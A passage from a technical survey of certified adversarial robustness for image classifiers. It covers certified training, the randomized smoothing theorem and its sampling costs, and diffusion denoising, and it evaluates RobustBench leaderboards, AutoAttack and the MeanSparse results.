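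The larger CIFAR-10 network is more accurate but certifies fewer inputs at a radius of 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images added to the training data, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% standard accuracy and certified 81.7% of inputs at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same kind of network three ways on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Standard accuracy was 51.16% after ordinary training, 48.48% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 15.96% after IBP training at the same radius, with 6.13% of pictures certified. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came with the bounds, since adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than three points. Later methods are much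 better, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the benchmark's CNN-7 still misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures.

The usual explanation is that loose bounds penalise useful weights, like w in the toy network. The gains from SABR and MTL-IBP support this, because both methods reduce the influence of the interval bound. But it can't be the whole explanation if a closer approximation of the worst-case loss doesn't reliably give a better network. *CTBENCH* (2024), which introduced a library and benchmark for certified training, found that certified models share many mistakes and have fewer active units. The shared mistakes suggest that some pictures are hard for all these methods. The paper also found that carefully reducing regularisation, the pressure towards simpler networks, is crucial at large radii.

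### Comparing training methods fairly

Developers can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy and vice versa, so a single pair of figures is little help in judging a training method. For example, of CNN-7 and its wide version at 2/255, one has higher certified accuracy and the other has higher standard accuracy.

*CTBENCH* found that published comparisons of certified training methods used different training schedules and verifiers, and poorly tuned settings. It reran the methods under equal conditions. Almost all did better than their original papers had reported, and the newer methods' advantage shrank considerably.

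*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* criticises *CTBENCH* in turn for tuning each method to one trade-off, often at the expense of standard accuracy. The study used CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training, to try 300 configurations of each method on each task. It kept the Pareto front, meaning the configurations that no other configuration beat on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. At the small radii, SABR was generally better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the differences between methods were modest, and even plain IBP had configurations on the Pareto front for all methods combined.

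Progress at 8/255 has been slow. The best certified accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 paper was 32.04%, and the benchmark's CNN-7 reached 35.49% in 2026. At 2/255, their IBP network reached a certified accuracy of 50.02%, which was not the best result even then, and the benchmark's CNN-7 reached 66.04%. The networks differ, so these are only rough measures of progress in training.

Many published figures are also too high, because researchers often choose settings by their results on the test set. The CTRAIN experiments did the same to stay comparable with earlier work. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate data made every front worse. An evaluator should ask which data the developer used to choose settings.

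Long time limits matter less for ranking methods. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, and at 2/255 it reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours. The researchers would rather training methods aim for networks that are quick to verify than gain extra certificates from ever longer time limits.

### Comparing figures across norms and radii

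LipNeXt's 71.2% on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with CNN-7's 66.04%, because the two figures are for different perturbation sets, neither of which contains the other. LipNeXt's is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which allows an attacker to change a single input value by up to 36 levels. CNN-7's is for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which limits the change in each value to 2 levels but allows a total change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.43.

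A certificate in one norm can be converted to another, but the converted certificate covers far fewer perturbations. For CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ2 proof at radius r covers an ℓ∞ radius of r/√3072, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 45.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.95/255. An ℓ∞ proof at 2/255 covers an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255. A network therefore looks weak when its certificate is converted to a norm it was not certified in. A fair comparison of two networks requires certifying both on the same inputs, in the same norm and at the same radius.

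## Certifying with random noise

Bound propagation and branch and bound follow a perturbation through every layer, which limits the size of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size. A program makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all with the network and returns the most common class. The network is called the base classifier, and the voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

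The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each input number, and is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the certified radii are around 1. A change that small barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

### The theorem

Mathias Lécuyer and others had already certified an ImageNet classifier in this way, but their proof gave a smaller radius than the votes justify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can support. Suppose the base classifier gives class A to a noisy copy of x with probability p_A, and gives the runner-up class with probability p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every point within an ℓ2 distance of less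 than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem also holds with a lower bound p in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p, which gives the common form

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), for p above 1/2.

To see why this holds, take two classes and a fixed shift δ. We know only that A has probability p when the noise is centred on x, and we want to know how low this probability can fall when the centre moves to x + δ. The worst base classifier gives A a region that has probability p under the noise around x but as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, this region consists of the points where the ratio of the noise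 density centred on x + δ to the density centred on x is lowest.

For two Gaussians with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To have probability p around x, it must end at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, A has probability

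Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

A network could have such a flat boundary, so p alone can't justify a larger radius. In the toy network, the boundary nearest to (0, 0) is flat. With σ = 0.5, about 99.36% of noisy copies get the correct class, and R is about 1.245, close to the base network's ℓ2 radius of 1.25. For other networks, the formula can greatly underestimate the radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

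### Selecting a class and estimating its share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it from samples:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and select the most common class.
2. Classify a larger number n of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the class's probability. With failure probability α, the bound exceeds the true value at most a fraction α of the time.
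4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh sample because a class may have won the first vote by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its probability.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and all n copies get the same class. If the class's true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives the lower bound p = α^(1/n):

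| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

Each row takes ten times as much work as the one before, and the gains shrink. Extra copies help even less when the vote is divided. If 95,000 of 100,000 copies get the same class, the certified radius is about 0.81, and infinitely many copies with the same share would raise it only to 0.82.

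The table also shows why certified accuracy drops suddenly in published curves. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no input can have a certified radius above about 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1 is 0% however robust the smoothed classifier is.

### What the failure probability covers

The 0.001 is the maximum chance, for any one input, that an unlucky draw of noise makes the program return a class and radius that don't hold for the smoothed classifier. It doesn't include the chance that the class itself is wrong, or the effect of rounding errors in the code that draws the noise.

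Over many inputs these chances add up. With 10,000 test inputs, up to 10 certificates may be false on average, and nobody can tell which ones. An evaluator who wants at most a 0.1% chance of even one false certificate can divide α by the number of inputs and use 10⁻⁷ for each. This shrinks the radius only slightly, from 1.91 to about 1.80 in the example with 100,000 unanimous copies.

Certified accuracy needs a smaller correction, since a few false certificates hardly change a percentage. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the program correctly classifies and certifies a share q of m test inputs, the true share is, with probability 1 − ρ, at least

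(q − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. With α = ρ = 0.001, the formula gives a lower bound of 48.0% for those pictures. The choice of pictures adds more uncertainty than the noise does, since Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 6 percentage points for 500 random pictures at 95% confidence.

### The certificate belongs to the vote

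A smoothing certificate covers the vote over noisy copies, not the base network itself. Suppose the base network misclassifies a tiny region 0.01 away from the cat picture. An attacker can fool the base network with a point in that region, but almost no noisy copies land there, so the region barely changes the vote or the certificate. If the operator later drops the vote to save time, the certificate no longer applies.

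The smoothed classifier can also be wrong where the base network is right. At (1.249, 0), the toy network answers correctly with a margin of 0.002. But with σ = 0.5, it misclassifies about 50.1% of the noisy copies of this point, so the smoothed classifier gets the point wrong.

In operation, the program can only sample the smoothed classifier, so Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the leading class isn't clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote of 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, gave the correct class for 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions much more common, because the vote may be almost evenly split close to the certified radius. Apart from the small failure probability, the certificate rules out a different answer there, but it doesn't rule out an abstention. If abstaining is as harmful as an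 error, the operator needs a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

A network trained only on clean pictures usually fails on noisy ones, which makes p too small to certify anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on pictures with the same noise added. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the two together as the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier.

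Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Developers train these image generators to recover a picture from a mixture

√a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture, so the program first looks up the noise level at which (1 − a)/a = σ². It then multiplies the noisy copy by √a, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. On ImageNet, the team combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean pictures, and trained nothing. The table compares their results on 1,000 pictures with those of 2019. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is in brackets.

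| ℓ2 radius | Training on noise, 2019 | Diffusion denoising, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%, so the gain was 14 points. Carlini and colleagues claim to beat all earlier methods up to radius 2, but their comparison includes a method that reached 39.8% at radius 1.5 and 30.4% at radius 2, slightly above their 38.1% and 29.5%. At radius 3, the same method reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds content when there is a lot of noise, so the classifier recognises something that wasn't in the original.

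Running all the denoising steps made this worse, because each step adds new noise and fills in convincing but wrong details. A multi-step method that adds no new noise did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

Some of the gain came from extra data. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0% certified accuracy, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes part of the remaining accuracy loss to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate, which make denoised images differ from the classifier's training images. It reports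 a new best result for diffusion denoising after correcting for this difference.

### Choosing the noise for each input

The 2022 figures come from several smoothed classifiers, because the team picked the best σ for each radius. The classifier with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 uses σ = 0.25 and certifies nothing at radius 1. The one with 29.5% at radius 2 uses σ = 1 and certifies only 50.0% at radius 0.5.

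Letting σ depend on the input can break the proof, because the theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, and a small change to the input might also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ only needs to stay constant around the input being certified. Its proof uses the fact that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so a smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant even if the base network has no useful one.

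The method uses two votes. The first adds noise of a fixed size to the input and chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This vote is itself a smoothed classifier, so it has a radius within which the chosen σ can't change. The second vote classifies the input using that σ and gives another radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each vote gets half the failure probability.

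Sun and colleagues report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, where Multiscale is the best earlier method with input-dependent noise:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
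| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper's summary reports relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are gains of 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at all three radii, even without fine-tuning. A fixed σ is therefore the better starting point for an evaluator who needs certificates at one known radius. Dual smoothing is more useful when a single system has to give certificates over a wide range of radii. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds per input with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

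### Running cost and faster certification

Certification is slow because the network must run once for every noisy copy. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one GPU. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days. A deterministic certificate from a Lipschitz bound needs only one run. The usual reply is that the operator has to run certification only when a radius is needed, and an ordinary prediction can use 100 copies.

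Better statistical methods can also reduce the computation needed. A confidence sequence is a bound that stays valid after every new sample, so the program can stop as soon as the result is good enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method of this type took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 9.8. It certified 40.9% of pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 41.4% for ordinary smoothing.

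Their own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), runs the network once on the clean input, with no noisy runs. It computes how the features before the last layer change with each input number, treats this relationship as linear to estimate how noise would spread the class scores, and adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It then approximates the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses the resulting lower bound as p in σΦ⁻¹(p).

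LBS took 0.7 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing, and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer without a powerful GPU, the time for one network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. With σ = 0.5, the reported certified accuracy of LBS on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 81.1%, about twice that of ordinary smoothing with a noise-trained network.

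Lin and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish their claim that LBS preserves the formal guarantee. The theorem requires a lower bound on how often the actual network assigns the class to noisy copies of the input. LBS bounds how often the class has the highest probability in samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is a different quantity unless the approximations are exact. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10. The paper bounds the error of the Dirichlet step when the scores vary little, but this bound contains an unknown constant, omits the error of the linear step and isn't used to calculate the certified radius.

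The paper's results also suggest that LBS has a large error. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of pictures at radius 0, while LBS certifies 85.4%. A certificate at radius 0 means only that the correct class has more than half the vote. Ordinary smoothing counts real votes, and with 100,000 copies it can miss a majority only when the vote is almost tied. If both methods used the same network and pictures, LBS certified about 77% of the pictures without support from the real votes. The theorem doesn't cover LBS as a classifier itself either, because the linear approximation changes from one input to the next. LBS may be useful as a quick estimate, but its radii shouldn't count towards certified accuracy. Anyone can check a claimed value of p by classifying a few thousand noisy copies.

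### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that look implausible or that the network classifies with low confidence, then take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can invalidate the usual radius. If nine out of ten copies are discarded and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the ordinary formula with p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that class. The theorem applies to this 9% rather than to the 90%, because the share of discarded copies can change as the input changes.

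The counterexample has a single number as input and uses noise with σ = 1. The program discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, then assigns class 0 to those below −1 and class 1 to those above 1. For the input −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula therefore certifies a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

Counting discarded copies in the total corrects the radius. At −0.1, 18.4% of all copies are kept and labeled class 0, and 13.6% are kept and labeled class 1. The two-class form of the theorem then gives a radius of ½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. This correction needs no extra runs of the network. The uncorrected radius is still valid if the kept region is convex, as with a filter that keeps exactly the copies inside a fixed box. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the uncorrected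 radii of a published confidence filter.

### ℓ∞ radii in high dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, and a ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d, where d is the number of input values. The worst-case base classifier from the proof shows that no larger ℓ∞ radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The best diffusion result at that ℓ2 radius is 65.5% certified accuracy, close to the 66.04% of the benchmark's CNN-7 at 2/255, although the smoothed classifier used a network pretrained on more data and its certificates have a failure probability. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, dual smoothing certifies 8.83% of images, far below CNN-7's 35.49% at 8/255.

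A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The 71.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of one brightness level. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that would require a σ of about 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Cohen and colleagues respond to the general worry about dimension by arguing that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture gives a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise in each value. A classifier could therefore handle four times the σ on the larger picture, which would give four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also grows fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same instead of shrinking. The argument works for enlarged versions of the same picture, but less well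 if the task depends on fine detail that averaging removes. In the diffusion experiments, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures had already fallen to 60.0% at σ = 1.

Cohen and colleagues suggested another reply in 2019, which is to look for noise better suited to ℓ∞. But Avrim Blum and others argued in a 2020 paper, cited by Lin and colleagues, that random smoothing may be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images under any noise distribution. For large images and an ℓ∞ threat model, an evaluator should convert a smoothing certificate to ℓ∞ before relying on it, and expect a radius of a few brightness levels at most.

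## Comparing models on robustness leaderboards

A model's accuracy under attack depends on the test inputs, the norm, the radius and the attack, so figures from two papers are comparable only if all four match. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that fixes these. Earlier comparisons went out of date quickly. The NeurIPS competitions in 2017 and 2018 covered only the defences that existed at their deadlines, and the RobustML site relied on outside researchers, who tested the defences too rarely.

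### Fixed tasks and their leaders

Each board for adversarial robustness has one dataset, one norm and one radius. The attacker knows the whole model and succeeds by causing any wrong answer. These are the leaders, with CIFAR-100 being a set of small pictures in 100 classes:

| Dataset, norm and radius | Leading network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
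| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

The ℓ∞ figures for CIFAR-10 come from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026, and those for CIFAR-100 from RobustBench as of 3 April. The ℓ2 and ImageNet figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a mirror of the project's documentation. The copy used here dates from 28 February 2026, but the mirror had last synchronised about six months earlier.

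The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. Croce and colleagues report only the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy and leave out certified accuracy, a lower bound that they consider much looser. One entry on the CIFAR-10 board, trained for certification, has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The leader has 73.71% accuracy under attack, but the board lists no lower bound for it.

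### Which models can enter

A fixed attack is useful only against models that it can attack properly. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of classifier:

- **Classifiers with zero gradients**, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient-free attacks are weaker, and nobody has found a standard way to build the smooth approximation that an adaptive attacker would use.
- **Classifiers that use randomness.** Averaging the gradients over many runs isn't always enough to attack them. Their answer to the same input can also change between runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
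- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing gradients through the solver is very difficult or very expensive.

The rules exclude some good defences. Randomized smoothing, for example, is excluded because it uses randomness, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they will lift a restriction once someone finds a reliable standard test for the kind of model it excludes. Until then, they prefer a leaderboard with fewer kinds of model to one with greatly overestimated figures.

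*Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, a list from a community archive, doesn't apply these rules, and its top result suggests why they matter. A 2021 defence with "stochastic" in its name leads with 82.6% under AutoAttack, almost nine points above RobustBench's leader. The defence may be that robust, or its randomness may have disrupted the attack, and we can't tell which from the AutoAttack figure alone.

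Developers also have to publish a paper and share the network's weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. Entries without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

### The warning flag and the best-known attack

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some models that satisfy all the rules. The first clear case was k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but more than 10 points of the drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack, a sign of masked gradients. When the maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

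AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. The leaderboard shows this warning in its own column. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which it lists in another column.

The two columns can differ a lot. In 2021, a defence that added a differential-equation layer to an existing network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by several points. Its row carries the warning, and its robust accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators tested it on adversarial examples computed on the original network. That is lower than the original network's own robust accuracy of 66.56%.

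### Reading the MeanSparse row

MeanSparse is a method from June 2024 that modifies a network after training. It inserts an operation that removes small variations of the network's internal values around their averages. The row for MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 board of RobustBench reads as follows:

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | Position by best-known robust accuracy |
| Standard accuracy | 75.13% | Share of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly |
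| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 44.78% | Share that also survives the standard test |
| Best-known robust accuracy | 42.25% | Share that survives the strongest attack so far |
| AutoAttack potentially unreliable | No | Square Attack gave no warning |
| Extra data | Yes | Training used pictures from outside the dataset |
| Architecture | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | The network, with the added operation |

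According to a note under the title, the lower figure comes from AutoAttack's gradient attacks, adapted to use a smooth approximation of the MeanSparse operation when computing gradients. MeanSparse removes small variations around the average, so it is flat there and ordinary gradients through it are often zero. The adapted attack made the model misclassify 253 more of the 10,000 test images.

MeanSparse therefore ranks below the network it modifies, which has 42.66%. Under AutoAttack alone it would have led by more than two points. The same thing happened on the other boards. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the AutoAttack figures for ℓ2 and ImageNet:

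| Task | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Same architecture without it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, Swin-L | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

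These figures remove the evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust. They don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because both columns of best-known figures are upper bounds and the networks faced different attacks. Neither the entry rules nor the warning flag caught the problem on the CIFAR boards, so someone had to read the defence and adapt the attack to find it.

It is easy to rank models by the wrong column. In a July 2026 preprint, Bunzel ranks them by the AutoAttack figure and so names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on all four tasks. The extra-data column is also unreliable. RobustBench marks MeanSparse as using extra data but does not mark the network it modifies, although the training was the same. The notes under the paper titles are more informative because they give the number of synthetic images.

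### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

In late 2020, the home page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, put the CIFAR-10 record at 65.87%. By the best-known figures of April 2026, these networks raised it:

| Published | Robust accuracy | Network | Additional training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
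| ICML 2023 | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| BMVC 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| ICML 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. Three of the five networks have the same architecture, so larger networks can't explain the rise from 65.87% to 70.69%.

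The CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench also give a rough idea of how much synthetic images help. WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10 images. Later versions reached 64.20% with one million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better image generator. In that last step, the generator's quality apparently mattered more than the number of images, though the training methods also changed.

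Larger networks are more robust when the training data stay the same. A 2021 paper trained three networks on 100 million synthetic images each. Robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.50% for PreActResNet-18 to 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

The current leader, WideResNet-94-16, scores 73.71% and comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as network size and amount of data. The paper's other network on the board, the smaller WideResNet-82-8, scores 71.59%. Both were trained with 300 million synthetic images.

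The study also included a human evaluation, which is relevant to how high the record can go. If an attack within the radius can make a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture of a cat look like a dog to people, "cat" may no longer be the right answer. The leaderboard would still count "dog" as an error, so a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would score below 100%.

The 2024 leader was still at the top of the board in April 2026. This may reflect a lack of submissions more than a lack of progress. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on any of the four boards, and the project's code was last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

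Some strong results were never added to the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a billion-parameter network, trained on a billion images, that kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The ImageNet leader in the mirrored documentation has 59.68%. A developer who treats the top entry as the limit of what is possible would underestimate it by about 11 points.

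### Small gaps between ranks

The top two ImageNet networks differ by 0.12 percentage points, which is six pictures in the documented 5,000-picture test. This gap would be statistically convincing only if there were very few other pictures on which one network survived the attack and the other failed. Two separately trained networks are likely to differ on many more.

On CIFAR-100, the leader is ahead of MeanSparse by 41 of 10,000 pictures. Chance could produce a gap of that size if the two networks' outcomes differed on more than about 440 pictures. The leaderboard doesn't publish results for each picture, but anyone with both networks can count how many pictures they differ on.

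The attack adds a larger uncertainty. Adapting it lowered the MeanSparse figures by 2.2 to 3.2 points, while the top two networks on each board are less than one point apart. A rank near the top therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into breaking each network. This favors new entries, because nobody has yet had time to design attacks against them.

Evaluators can examine a close result with the Model Zoo, the project's shared collection of networks. A short program downloads a network by name and attacks it. In the documentation's example, two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce a network's accuracy to 52% on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, while all four reduce it to 59.53% on the whole test set. The weaker test gave the lower figure because its sample was small, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

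The collection also helps researchers test attacks better. They used to try new attacks mostly on the same two well-known networks. On one of these, the best and second-best attacks differ by 0.03 percentage points, or three pictures, which is weak evidence of how they would perform on other networks.

### Overfitting to AutoAttack

Developers can run AutoAttack as often as they like while designing a defence and keep any change that raises the score, even if it only makes counterexamples harder to find. This can happen unintentionally when a team tries twenty variants and submits the one that scores best, because a variant that happens to disrupt AutoAttack has a good chance of being the one submitted.

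On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, the best known robust accuracy is more than 0.2 points below the AutoAttack figure for only five of the 98 robust models. This gives some support to Croce and colleagues' view that AutoAttack is accurate for most models that meet the rules, but the two figures also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack. The five exceptions include three of the seven highest-ranked entries, which attract the most attention from attackers.

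The maintainers accept part of the criticism. In late 2020, the home page claimed that robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks for models that met certain restrictions. In the current documentation, Croce and colleagues write "mostly without adaptive attacks". They now describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, invite outsiders to submit better results, and say they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without tuning did consistently better with a similar amount of computation. They defend a fixed test mainly because adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time and two experts may attack the same model differently.

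### Corruptions and other kinds of attack

The leaderboard also ranks models on common corruptions, which are changes such as fog, blur and noise that occur without an attacker. ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet pictures altered in this way at several levels of severity. The score is the average accuracy over all types and levels. A model that fails completely in fog can still score well if it is accurate on the other corruptions, so the score doesn't measure performance against an attacker, who would choose the corruption the model handles worst.

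A network that is robust to attacks isn't necessarily robust to every corruption. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest fog, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classify 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. But such training helps on average over all corruptions. The ordinary network scores 73.46%, while one of the adversarially trained networks scores 82.82%. The best entry on the corruption leaderboard, a compressed network built for this kind of robustness, scores 92.78%.

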